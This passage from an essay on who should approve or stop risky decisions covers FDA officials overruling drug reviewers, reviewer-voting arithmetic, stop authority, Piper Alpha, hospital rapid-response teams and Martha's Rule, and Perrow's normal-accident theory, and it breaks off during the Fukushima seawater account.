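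Janet Woodcock, director of the FDA's drug centre, wanted to approve eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. She told the reviewers that nobody knew how much dystrophin patients needed to benefit, because no earlier drug had raised it, and that the studies behind the 10% threshold had used measurements too unreliable to compare. She said even six more months of walking would matter a great deal to a boy with the disease. She also argued that regulators worry about approving a useless drug and give little thought to rejecting a useful one, although patients bear most of the harm from the second mistake. The outside committee voted 7–6 against accelerated approval, and three of the six votes in favour came from the consumer and patient representatives.

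Woodcock told the reviewers on 4 May 2016 that she intended to approve the drug, before she had seen even drafts of their final reviews. When she later circulated her own reasoning, only three people commented, and only one challenged its substance. One reviewer with a good knowledge of the research on dystrophin kept quiet because the decision seemed already made. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that subordinates will withdraw in this way when they expect their superior to overrule them.

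Unger appealed. The board found that he had been given every chance to argue his case, so it saw no reason to send the decision back. But it noted that no one had formally reviewed his scientific objections. Only Woodcock had reviewed them at all, and she had settled the dispute "in her own favor". The board urged the Commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or convene a panel of experts. Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist who chaired the board, added that she thought the data were inadequate.

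Califf deferred to Woodcock, so one party to the dispute also decided it. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that he said he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved. BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016) reports his later explanation that he didn't think a political appointee "should be delving into individual product decisions". Both are respectable reasons for a Commissioner not to decide alone, but they don't justify refusing a panel, which would have supplied the expertise and limited political influence.

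Lincoln Daily News quoted Califf's warning that the weaknesses in eteplirsen's development should not set a broad precedent. The FDA then approved two sister drugs, in 2019 and 2021, also because of small rises in dystrophin. Europe's regulator refused eteplirsen in 2018, and Sarepta missed a 2021 deadline for confirming that the drug works. The confirmatory trial of the two sister drugs gave 225 boys either treatment or placebo for 96 weeks. Sarepta (2026) reported that treated boys climbed stairs 0.06 steps per second faster, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.309). Leaving out 23 boys whose measurements the pandemic had affected doubled the difference and brought it to borderline statistical significance. The trial didn't test eteplirsen, but the three drugs act in the same way, and the result favours Unger's view. All three are still on sale. BioSpace's *Sarepta secures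 early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs* gives 28 February 2027 as the FDA's deadline for deciding whether to grant the sister drugs full approval.

### Aducanumab

Specialists disagreed with each other about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. Biogen ran two identical trials of about 1,640 patients each, comparing a low dose, a high dose and a placebo over 18 months. It stopped both in March 2019 when an interim analysis predicted failure. The complete data later showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, patients on the high dose had declined slightly more than those on placebo. About a third of patients on the high dose had brain swelling, usually without symptoms.

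Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, appeared to work in one trial but not in another. The FDA's clinical reviewers thought the positive trial was sound and that the negative result could be explained, for example by too few patients getting the full dose for long enough. Tristan Massie, the lead statistician, thought the placebo group in the positive trial had done unusually badly, which would make the drug look effective when it wasn't. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside committee whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

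In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab by another route, accelerated approval. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and it had done so in both trials. The agency judged that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to slow the disease. It had told its advisory committee that it was not treating amyloid as a surrogate for clinical benefit, so the members never voted on this argument, and three of them resigned after the approval.

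Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reports that Peter Stein, who ran the Office of New Drugs, and Patrizia Cavazzoni, the drug centre's director, both published statements giving their reasons. Stein objected that Massie had compared subsets of patients within a group instead of whole groups. An outside statistician could check that argument without knowing anyone's rank, so it was a better basis for an override than Woodcock's appeal to her own judgement.

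The approval had little practical effect. The FDA narrowed the drug's label within weeks, and Medicare, which insures most older Americans, decided to pay for it only in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was discontinuing the drug and ending the confirmatory trial, which the FDA had allowed to run until about 2030, so nobody will find out whether aducanumab itself works. However, lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 people whose results were published in 2022. The statisticians had good reason to call the evidence for aducanumab weak, but the officials who overruled them may still have been right that clearing amyloid could help patients.

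### Elevidys

Elevidys, another Sarepta treatment for Duchenne, is a gene therapy that costs about $3.2 million for a single infusion. A virus carries a gene for a very short version of dystrophin into the muscles. Patients make plenty of it, so the disagreement was about whether such a short version functions like the full-length protein. In an early trial of 41 boys, the treated group's movement was not significantly better after 48 weeks, although the four- and five-year-olds seemed to do well. Reviewers recommended rejection, but the outside committee voted 8–6 in favour of approval. In June 2023 Peter Marks, who ran the biologics centre, overruled the reviewers and granted accelerated approval for boys aged four and five.

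The results of the confirmatory trial came out that October. It had 125 boys, and after a year the treated ones had gained 0.65 points more than the others on a 34-point movement scale, a difference that could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.24). They did better on some secondary measures, such as how fast they could get up from the floor. The reviewers followed the usual statistical rule that when a trial fails its main test, the secondary results are only hints, because with enough measures, some will nearly always show a difference by chance. Marks thought the secondary results were consistent enough to be convincing. In June 2024 he overruled the reviewers again, along with two senior officials at his own centre. He gave full approval for boys aged four and over who could walk and accelerated approval for those who couldn't.

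In March and June 2025, two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. The dose depends on body weight, so older boys receive far more of the virus. That July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. Sarepta first refused, then agreed, and shipments soon resumed for boys who could walk. In November the FDA withdrew the approval for boys who couldn't walk and added its strongest warning about liver damage.

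The reviewers had objected mainly that the evidence of benefit was weak, so the deaths do not simply prove them right. But when nobody knows whether a treatment helps, there is very little to weigh against a newly discovered danger. Whether Elevidys helps boys who can walk is still an open question. Sarepta (2026) says the evidence for them is growing, but the company sold $83.5 million of the treatment in the third quarter of 2026 and has a financial interest in saying so. It is also testing whether an immune-suppressing drug can make the treatment safe enough for boys who can't walk.

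### Facts, values and seniority

Each of these disputes combined a question of fact, whether the drug works, with a question of value, how much uncertainty dying patients should be allowed to accept. A little arithmetic separates them. Let *p* be the chance that a drug works, *B* the benefit if it does and *H* the harm if it doesn't. Approval does more good than harm when

*p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*)

Suppose a drug that works would give a boy 12 more months of walking, and a useless one would set him back the equivalent of one month through infusions, infections and disappointment. Approval is then worthwhile if the chance that the drug works is above 1/13, or about 8%. An official who puts the chance at 5% and one who puts it at 30% disagree about a fact. But suppose both put it at 20%, and one of them also counts the harm to later patients if companies learn that they can sell drugs without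 testing them properly. If that raises the total harm of approving a useless drug to the equivalent of six months, the threshold rises to 33% and that official says no, a disagreement that another muscle sample could not settle.

The memos on eteplirsen mix arguments about facts with arguments about values, often in the same paragraph. Unger's point about enzymes and structural proteins was factual. His fear of lowering the standard for every later drug was partly a prediction and partly a judgement about whose interests count. Woodcock's point about the two mistakes was about values. She also told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", since it couldn't afford to keep developing such drugs without an approval. That may well have been true, but it had no bearing on whether eteplirsen worked.

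Seniority is very little reason to defer to an official on the factual question. Woodcock cited thirty years at the FDA and long experience with drugs for rare diseases, which could help in judging how often surrogates correctly predict benefit. But an official can present that experience in a form others can check, such as a list of earlier drugs with equally small effects that went on to help patients. Unger had looked for an accelerated approval based on such a small change and found none.

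How much a dying boy may risk is a question of value, and the reviewers' months with the data give them no special right to decide it. A senior official has a somewhat better claim, because she answers to elected politicians and sees how a decision affects other drugs. But her discretion is limited. Unger pointed out that when Congress asked the FDA in 2012 to be more flexible, it expressly left the standards of evidence unchanged. Patients know best what a chance of more time is worth to them, but they can only weigh the odds they have heard, and Sarepta's publicity had badly misled these families. The decision also affects patients who will need a better drug in ten years, who were not at the hearing.

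Sometimes officials can avoid the conflict. Unger proposed testing much higher doses of eteplirsen in the trial already under way, and letting other boys have the drug meanwhile through a programme for unapproved treatments. Families willing to take the chance could have done so without the FDA declaring that the drug met its standard. (Sarepta would have earned far less, and Woodcock doubted that it could survive.)

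Where that isn't possible, it is best to settle the values in advance and in writing. A Commissioner could set out how small an effect is enough to approve a drug for a fatal disease with no treatment, and leave the career staff to apply the rule to each drug. The Commissioner would then make the judgment that a political appointee has the best claim to make, without choosing between companies. Woodcock had complained that the Office of New Drugs never wrote such guidance, though she had for years run the centre that oversaw it.

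### Decisions move up in 2025 and 2026

Califf had considered it his duty to stay out of product decisions. Under Marty Makary, who became Commissioner in 2025, senior officials took a much larger part in them. In June 2025 Makary announced a voucher programme that promised decisions in one or two months for drugs that served national priorities. According to the Associated Press article *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*, a committee of senior leaders voted on these drugs, and the staff reviewers had no vote. Vinay Prasad, who had succeeded Marks at the biologics centre and was also the agency's top medical officer, led the committee.

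The drug centre's director, George Tidmarsh, declined to sign approvals under the programme because he doubted that it was legal. The authority to sign then passed to Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, who also declined after looking into the law. It passed next to a deputy who worked under Prasad and was less independent of the committee than Tidmarsh or Brenner.

There was a serious case for the programme. Ordinary reviews take most of a year, which is a long time for a patient with no other treatment, and leaders who can assign staff and settle arguments quickly may shorten them. Dan Troy, formerly the FDA's top lawyer, told the Associated Press that the law gives a Commissioner broad discretion over how to organise reviews. A health department spokesman said the programme still put rigorous science first.

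Critics doubted that anyone could do the same review in a tenth of the time. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who was one of the three to resign over aducanumab, said the arrangement completely reversed the normal process, which used to be led by the scientists immersed in the data. Reviewers of an Eli Lilly obesity pill said that when they raised gaps in the chemistry data, a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The White House was also giving vouchers to companies that agreed to cut their prices, which gave the administration a stake in the outcome. Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran the drug centre in late 2025, said that the firewall between political appointees and reviews had been breached (Sutter, 2026, *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*).

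Older kinds of override also continued. In September 2025 the FDA approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a rare disorder, after a trial with ten patients and no placebo group. BioSpace's *FDA overruled reviewers in approving Stealth’s Barth syndrome treatment* reports that an office director, Hylton Joffe, signed the approval against the reviewers' advice. An office director usually signs such approvals and works much closer to the evidence than a committee of agency leaders does.

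Senior officials also began to stop or restrict products that reviewers favoured. In May 2025 Prasad overruled reviewers who wanted to approve two COVID-19 vaccines for a broad range of ages, and limited the vaccines to people over 65 and younger people with health problems. In published memos, he argued that most healthy younger people already had some immunity, so even rare side effects might outweigh the benefit. Many other scientists disputed his estimate, which they could do because he had published his reasons.

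The case of Tzield, Sanofi's diabetes drug, was more obscure. BioSpace's *Sanofi requests removal of Tzield from CNPV program after Høeg gets involved* reports that staff wanted to approve a new use of the drug, but Tracy Beth Høeg, the drug centre's acting director, thought the risks outweighed the benefits. She had some grounds for caution, since the agency had learned of two seizures, a blood clot and a death among patients, though Sanofi said nothing linked the death to the drug. But the disagreement became public through anonymous sources, in the same week that Makary said on television that every decision in his time had followed the primary reviewers' recommendation. BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’* reports that Høeg's successor confirmed her intervention in a memo in June.

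By then Prasad, Makary and Høeg had all left. BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* reports that 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers had won approval by November 2026, and that the senior committee had become inactive and played no part in the latest two approvals. The FDA says the pilot continues. On 1 December, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that Brenner, who had declined to sign the voucher approvals, would lead the agency.

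### What would justify an override

Marks used his position to approve a treatment that reviewers opposed, and Prasad used the same position to restrict vaccines that reviewers supported. A standard for overrides should therefore be one that people would accept without knowing whether the next director will favor approval or restriction.

Reviewers should finish and sign their reviews before the senior official announces a conclusion, or they will stop arguing, as some of Woodcock's staff did. The official's memo should then answer the strongest objection and judge separately how likely the drug is to work and how likely it would have to be to work for approval to be worthwhile. If the disagreement is mainly about how likely the drug is to work, and the official is a party to it, a panel that includes outsiders should examine it. The drug centre's staff estimated that a panel on eteplirsen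 could take 50 working days, which is short compared with the years patients have since spent taking the drug.

The FDA should also publish the dissent, so that doctors and patients can see how contested a decision was and researchers can find out who tends to be right. MacGregor and colleagues worried that a newer style of review, which combines everyone's findings in one document, might hide such disagreements. Rejections are harder to study because the 30-day rule covers only approvals. The FDA began publishing its rejection letters in 2025, but *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reports that it seems to have paused this too.

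An approval that rests on uncertain evidence needs a deadline for better evidence. Unger warned in 2016 that the FDA had never successfully withdrawn a drug because its benefit went unconfirmed. Congress has since made withdrawal easier, and in 2022 it let the agency require that the confirming trial be under way before approval. Elevidys's confirming trial finished on time and failed its main test, yet it led to a wider approval, so a deadline alone would not have been enough. The official should write down beforehand what result would count as failure, and someone else should judge whether it has occurred.

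Overrides that block a product need a different kind of check, because patients who never receive a drug produce no evidence that it would have helped them. The official should state in writing what further evidence would change the decision and set a date to reconsider it. In February 2026 Prasad refused to begin reviewing Moderna's new flu vaccine, a decision that the FDA quickly reversed. The agency also told uniQure, which makes a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, that it needed a trial with sham surgery, but accepted the company's existing trial after the agency's leadership changed. Without written conditions, a company cannot tell whether the obstacle is its data or the views of the current leadership.

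## Choosing how many must agree to proceed and who may stop

At the FDA, one official decides whether to approve a drug, whatever the reviewers recommended. An organisation can instead require several people to agree before something goes ahead, or let any one of several people approve it. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares these arrangements, assuming that every reviewer sometimes rejects good projects and accepts bad ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project has to pass each reviewer in turn. In a *polyarchy*, a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another, and it needs only one approval to proceed.

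With two reviewers, a hierarchy approves a project only if both approve it, while a polyarchy approves it if at least one does. If each reviewer independently approves with probability *p*, the hierarchy approves with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability 2*p* − *p*². For example, if each reviewer approves 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, the hierarchy approves 81% of good projects and 1% of bad ones, while the polyarchy approves 99% and 19%. Which is better depends on how harmful it is to reject a good project compared with approving a bad one.

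Organisations can end up with a polyarchy by accident. When two senior FDA officials declined to sign approvals under the voucher programme, the authority to sign passed to a third, so one willing official was enough. Anyone who may try another office after a refusal also needs only one approval.

### Adding a second reviewer

In the earlier release example, one system in ten is unsafe, releasing a safe system gains 5 units, and releasing an unsafe one loses 100. The first reviewer flags 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, which gives an average gain of 3.05 units per system reviewed. We can add a second, independent reviewer who flags only half of the unsafe systems and 10% of the safe ones.

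| Rule | Safe systems released, of 900 | Unsafe systems released, of 100 | Average if an unsafe release loses 100 | Average if it loses 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer decides alone | 810 | 10 | +3.05 | −5.95 |
| Both must approve | 729 | 5 | +3.15 | −1.36 |
| Either may approve | 891 | 55 | −1.05 | −50.55 |
| Both must approve, but the second catches nothing the first missed | 729 | 10 | +2.65 | −6.36 |

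Requiring both approvals halves the number of unsafe releases, but the average outcome barely improves because the second reviewer also blocks 81 safe systems. The gain is 95 units per 1,000 systems, and the second reviewer has to examine the 820 systems that the first one passed. If each examination costs more than about 0.12 units, the second review isn't worth having.

The best rule depends on the size of the loss. With these two reviewers, letting either approve is best if an unsafe release would cause a loss of less than 9 units. From 9 to 81, the first reviewer should decide alone, and above 81 both should have to agree. A company choosing which slogans to test can let any manager approve one, but the same rule would be reckless for a launch.

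Requiring both approvals raises the loss at which release stops being worthwhile from 405 to 729. If the loss is 1,000, the organisation should hold everything back until it has better evidence. A third reviewer with a separate test as good as the second reviewer's would raise the average to +0.78, but the improvement would come from the test. A senior official who reads the first two reports and signs adds no evidence unless she finds a mistake in them.

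A group can also use a rule other than unanimity. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, worked out how large a committee should be and how many of its members should have to agree. With three independent reviewers, each as good as the first one here, the average is +4.09 if two must approve and +3.27 if all three must. The majority rule does better because two reviewers can outvote one who raises a careless false alarm. But if an unsafe release loses 1,000, unanimity does better, at +3.18 against +1.57, because a majority can also outvote the one reviewer who noticed the danger.

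### When reviewers make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. The last row of the table drops that assumption for unsafe systems. There, the second reviewer finds only dangers that the first has already found but adds false alarms, so the organisation does worse than with one reviewer.

Real cases usually fall somewhere in between. The unsafe systems that a good first reviewer misses tend to be the difficult ones, so a second reviewer who catches half of all unsafe systems may catch far fewer of these. In this example, the second reviewer has to catch about 40% of what the first missed just to make up for the extra false alarms. An organisation should therefore judge a second reviewer by the share of the first reviewer's misses they catch, not by their overall record. It can estimate that share by giving the second reviewer old cases that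 the first reviewer passed and that later turned out to be dangerous.

Two people who read the same test report will often miss the same thing. At Thiokol and NASA, many engineers looked at the damaged O-rings over several years, but they compared the same flights and mostly reached the same conclusion. A second reviewer is more useful if they use a different method or different data, or work for a different employer. A unanimous poll of twenty teams that all rely on one investigation is much weaker evidence than twenty separate findings.

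People may also check less carefully when they know somebody else will check after them. If the first reviewer here catches 88% of unsafe systems instead of 90% as a result, the whole benefit of the second reviewer disappears.

### Why stopping should be easier than starting

When everyone must approve a release, each reviewer can prevent it, but that veto ends once the release goes ahead. *Stop authority* is the power to halt an activity without first getting permission, and it can be given to much more junior people than the power to approve. Approval commits other people to a danger, so there are good reasons to leave it to a senior person who can be held to account and can see the whole danger. A halt usually causes some delay, but a senior person can reverse it the next morning, and the first person to notice the danger may be a technician on a night shift.

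Suppose stopping the work causes a loss of 1 unit, whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of 100 if it is. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is above 1%. Someone who stops the work whenever the chance is 5% makes the right decision each time, even though nineteen of every twenty stops will look unnecessary afterwards.

It is better for a stop to hold the activity only until somebody has looked into the concern than to block it for good. If ten people each have a final veto, and each independently flags 10% of safe systems, together they will block 65% of the safe ones. Suppose that the second reviewer's flag leads to a fuller examination that subtracts 1 unit from the result and always gets the right answer. The average rises from +3.15 to +3.46, because the 81 safe systems that the reviewer flagged are released after all. An examination that is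 sometimes wrong, as any real one is, can still recover some of the value lost to a final veto.

The case for making it easy to stop is weaker when stopping is dangerous, as it is halfway through surgery. A person who can halt such a procedure needs to know nearly as much as the person who approved it. Halting an AI release for a day is seldom dangerous, unless people already depend on the system for something urgent.

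### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) reviews the findings of the public inquiry led by Lord Cullen. It was too easy to start one of the platform's pumps, and nearby platforms took too long to shut down.

Piper Alpha had two pumps for condensate, a liquid that was mostly propane. Maintenance staff had isolated pump A for one job and, under a separate permit, had removed its pressure relief valve and covered the opening with a metal plate. At about 9:45 p.m. pump B cut out and would not restart. The operators knew pump A was out of service, but apparently not that its valve was gone. Suspended permits were kept in the safety office, filed by trade, not by location. The inquiry's most likely explanation is that the operators started pump A and condensate leaked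 from the plate.

The company's procedure could have prevented this. It required maintenance and operations staff to inspect the work and sign off the permit together. But both groups were busy at the change of shift, and maintenance staff had got into the habit of signing alone and leaving the permit behind. In practice, one person's sign-off had become enough, although the written procedure still required two.

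The first explosion on Piper Alpha, at about 10 p.m., cut off communications. Two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, kept pumping oil into the pipeline to shore that all three shared. A shutdown valve on Piper Alpha seems not to have closed tightly, so their oil flowed backwards onto the burning platform and fed a fire beside its gas pipes. The first gas pipe burst at about 10:20. Tartan began to shut down its oil production at about 10:40 and Claymore at about 11:00. Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the oil sooner would probably have helped, but that shutting off the gas almost certainly would not have, since the gas pipelines could not be emptied in time.

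Accounts differ on why the neighbouring platforms took so long to stop pumping. Road Safety Education Victoria's *SS4U Module 1 Tutorial case study Piper Alpha* attributes the delay to company pressure to keep producing. Macleod and Richardson, whose account is much fuller, attribute it to the loss of communications. If they are right, Piper Alpha is weaker evidence for stop authority than it first appears, because a manager with full authority to stop still has to recognise when to use it. But it is good evidence against waiting for an instruction to stop. The neighbours had about twenty minutes before the first gas pipe burst, and a needless shutdown would have lost them some oil production. Losing contact with a platform on the same pipeline should have been reason enough to stop pumping.

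Cullen put the main responsibility for safety on the people who create the risks and those who work with them. The regulations that followed in 1992 carried out some of his main recommendations, according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. They required operators to write a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that an installation is safe enough for its stated use, and to get the regulator to accept it. Operators now needed permission from outside the company to operate, while people on the platform kept day-to-day responsibility for safety.

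### Calling for help on a hospital ward

Hospitals have tested something close to stop authority in a randomised trial. Patients on ordinary wards often get visibly worse for some time before their hearts stop. Traditionally, a worried nurse told a junior doctor, who might then have to persuade a senior one. With a *rapid response team*, also called a medical emergency team, ward staff can call in people with intensive care skills when a patient meets written criteria, without a senior doctor's permission. The call gets the patient a second assessment that the doctor in charge cannot prevent, though it does not halt the treatment plan.

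The MERIT study investigators (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, ran a *cluster-randomised* trial, randomising whole hospitals rather than individual patients. They assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce such teams and 11 to carry on as usual. After two months of baseline measurements, the hospitals introducing teams spent four months training staff in when and how to call them. The investigators then counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care for six months.

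| Per 1,000 admissions | Usual care | Emergency team |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Any of the three outcomes | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Calls nearly tripled. All three outcomes were somewhat less common in the hospitals with teams, but the differences could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.64 for the combined measure).

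Critics replied that the trial was too small to find a benefit. *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) explains that the investigators had planned to detect a 30% reduction, but outcomes were rarer and varied more between hospitals than expected, so they would have needed over 100 hospitals. Chrysochoou and Gunn also suggest that the comparison hospitals may have picked up the idea from medical journals, or that their cardiac arrest teams already did much the same job. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths did fall over the period in the two groups combined. However, *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* notes that nobody publicised the study in the comparison hospitals, which had agreed to leave their arrest teams unchanged.

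The trial's more important finding for stop authority is that staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care, even though every member of staff had the criteria attached to their identity badge. The trial therefore tested a right that people seldom used. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery*, a study of one hospital that spent a year preparing its staff, reported 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients and lower long-term mortality. The hospital may have improved for other reasons, but the comparison makes it hard to treat MERIT as conclusive about teams that staff do call.

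Later evidence leans in favour of the teams but does not settle the matter. According to *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome and cost-effectiveness*, a Cochrane review found only two randomised trials good enough to include, MERIT and a trial of a nurse-led service. The second trial found fewer deaths in hospital, but the review called the evidence inconclusive. A national roll-out in the Netherlands was associated with fewer bad outcomes. For children, *Impact of Rapid Response Teams on Pediatric Care* cites a pooled estimate that cardiac and respiratory arrests outside intensive care fell by 38%, although some individual studies found no change.

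### Martha's Rule

England has since given patients and their families the right to call as well. Martha Mills was 13 when she died in 2021, after developing sepsis in a London hospital. Her parents had told staff several times that she was getting worse. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, which hospitals began to introduce in 2024, patients, relatives and staff can request an urgent review by a different team if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. Staff must also ask patients at least daily whether they feel better or worse.

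The right is deliberately narrow. *Martha's Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), a guide by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, stresses that families cannot insist on a particular test or treatment. They can make a qualified person come and look, but that person decides what to do.

The firm also reports that from September 2024 to July 2026, the latest period available, hospitals recorded 19,177 calls, 72% of them from families and carers. Of these calls, 5,660 concerned a patient who was rapidly getting worse. Those 5,660 calls led to 749 transfers to intensive, enhanced or specialist care and 2,683 other changes in treatment, so about 18% of all calls changed the care of a deteriorating patient.

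NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports that, up to March 2026, staff made about 14% of the calls, but 60% of their calls concerned acute deterioration, compared with 29% of calls from families and 20% of those from patients. Hospitals also use early warning scores, which add up measurements such as heart rate and temperature and prompt a review when the total is high enough. From June 2025, NHS England checked the last score before each call about a deteriorating patient. In 1,816 of 2,255 cases, the score would not have prompted a review, yet 1,248 of those patients then had a transfer or a change in treatment.

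These figures don't show how many lives the rule has saved, because there is no comparison group and some of these patients would have been moved to intensive care a few hours later anyway. NHS England publishes the data as management information and advises caution, and a fuller national evaluation is planned. The figures do show that families have not swamped hospitals with calls, which was a common worry. NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) reports 1,678 calls in July 2026, the most of any month so far. With roughly 1.5 million admissions a month nationally, that is about one call for every 900 admissions. A trial in seven emergency departments needed no extra clinical staff, and all emergency departments are due to have the rule by March 2028.

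Low numbers may also mean that people don't know about Martha's Rule. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) describes an interim evaluation, which found that 32% of the public had heard of the rule and that people with more education were four times as likely to have heard of it. The evaluation also found obstacles for patients who are isolated, have a cognitive impairment or speak little English. These patients may have nobody to call for them.

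### The costs of easy stopping

Seven in ten calls under Martha's Rule are not about acute deterioration. Some are still useful, since more than a third of these 9,145 calls up to March 2026 raised another clinical problem, such as late medication or a delayed test. But every call takes a skilled clinician away from other patients, and a team that keeps finding nothing wrong may start to arrive more slowly.

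People also switch off protections that activate at the wrong time. Piper Alpha's fire pumps were supposed to start automatically, but a pump that started while divers were in the water could suck a diver in. The crew set the pumps to manual whenever anyone was diving, which was most of the time. On the night of the fire, smoke and flames kept everyone from reaching the pumps to start them, and none of the platform's own water reached the fire. Other platforms had the same problem but used manual only while divers were close to the inlets. An organisation troubled by false alarms should look for a narrow exception like this before it weakens the alarm.

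Raising the alarm is also risky for the person who does it. A nurse who calls about a 5% danger will usually look wrong afterwards, in front of a consultant who may write her next reference. If she stays silent and the patient dies, the whole ward shares the blame. In *More than 500 lives may have been saved by Martha's Rule*, Luck quotes Martha's parents, who took the number of staff calls as "clear evidence" that hierarchy and some doctors' dislike of being challenged affect care every day. But the number could also be considered low. In March 2026 staff at 216 hospital sites made 156 calls, less than one per site, either because colleagues usually listen to them or because calling still feels risky.

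One remedy is to require staff to call. *Emergency critical care* cites a systematic review in which the best results came from mature, dedicated teams that staff had to call when a patient met the criteria. Those hospitals may have been better run in other ways, but the requirement could plausibly help because a nurse who has to call can tell the consultant that she had no choice. She still needs the right to call on a hunch about dangers the criteria don't cover, and managers who judge her by what she knew at the time.

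It also matters who can lift a stop. If the manager whose schedule has slipped can restart the work alone, a junior employee's stop may last only a few minutes. Restarting should require approval from someone outside that manager's team who has heard the concern from the person who raised it. On Piper Alpha, this would have meant speaking to whoever had removed the valve from pump A before restarting the pump.

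## Delegating in advance when there is no time to ask

The platforms next to Piper Alpha had about twenty minutes to stop pumping oil, and the first explosion had cut off the people who might have told them to. An organisation can prepare for such moments by delegating in advance, with the approver deciding what someone else may do without asking. This is harder when the person has to do something dangerous, such as fire a missile, than when they only have to stop doing something.

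### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems make this problem insoluble. Starting from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he rated technologies on their *interactive complexity* and *coupling*. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* defines interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, the parts depend so closely on each other that trouble spreads before anyone can step in.

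Complex systems need local discretion, because no one can write rules for every interaction in advance and the people nearby are most likely to work out what is happening. When a system is tightly coupled, it needs central direction, because one team's improvisation can wreck another's work and there is no time to discuss it. Rehearsed orders from the centre work well for a dam, which is tightly coupled but simple. University departments can decide for themselves because a university is complex but loosely coupled, so one department's mistakes are less likely to affect the others. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Its operators have to improvise and also stick to a plan, and Perrow thought no organisation could do both reliably.

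Perrow's own remedy, in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), was to split such systems into units connected by monitored links, even if that made them somewhat less efficient. If a fault in one unit takes hours to reach the next, someone has time to ask for approval.

### Organisations that shift authority in a crisis

Researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations manage both. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) draws on fieldwork in US air traffic control, on Navy aircraft carriers and at a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant. All three ran dangerous, fast-moving operations with far fewer failures than theory predicted.

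In quiet periods, high-reliability organisations such as aircraft carriers followed rank and written procedure. When the work sped up, authority moved to whoever had the most relevant skill, and senior people stepped back to watch and help. On a busy carrier deck, an experienced petty officer might temporarily direct people who outranked him. For certain emergencies, the crew had assigned and rehearsed everyone's role in advance. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts explain that a carrier cannot rely on its captain alone because nobody on or off the ship can know every task that safe flying requires. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later called this shift in authority "deference to expertise" in *Managing the Unexpected*.

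These organisations are hard to copy because they practise constantly and find out quickly when they are wrong. If a bad habit causes a visible scare once in every 1,000 operations, a carrier that lands 100 aircraft a day will have one about every ten days. At the same rate, an organisation that makes two high-consequence decisions a year will wait 500 years on average, so it can't learn from experience whom to defer to. Air traffic controllers also have more slack than Perrow's worst cases, because they keep aircraft miles apart. Perrow doubted that many organisations could keep up such discipline once it began to cost them money.

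### Seawater at Fukushima

A tsunami disabled the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. The next day, a man at the plant ended up deciding what to do with one of its reactors, although nobody had given him the authority.

TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* gives the company's own account. At about noon on 12 March, the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, ordered preparations to pump seawater into reactor 1, and TEPCO's president approved. An explosion then damaged the hoses. Shortly after 6 p.m. the company learned that the industry minister had ordered the injection, and pumping began at 7:04. About twenty minutes later, TEPCO's liaison at the prime minister's office reported that the office had not yet approved the injection. Headquarters felt that it could not continue without the prime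 minister's approval and decided to suspend the pumping. The liaison expected only a short pause.

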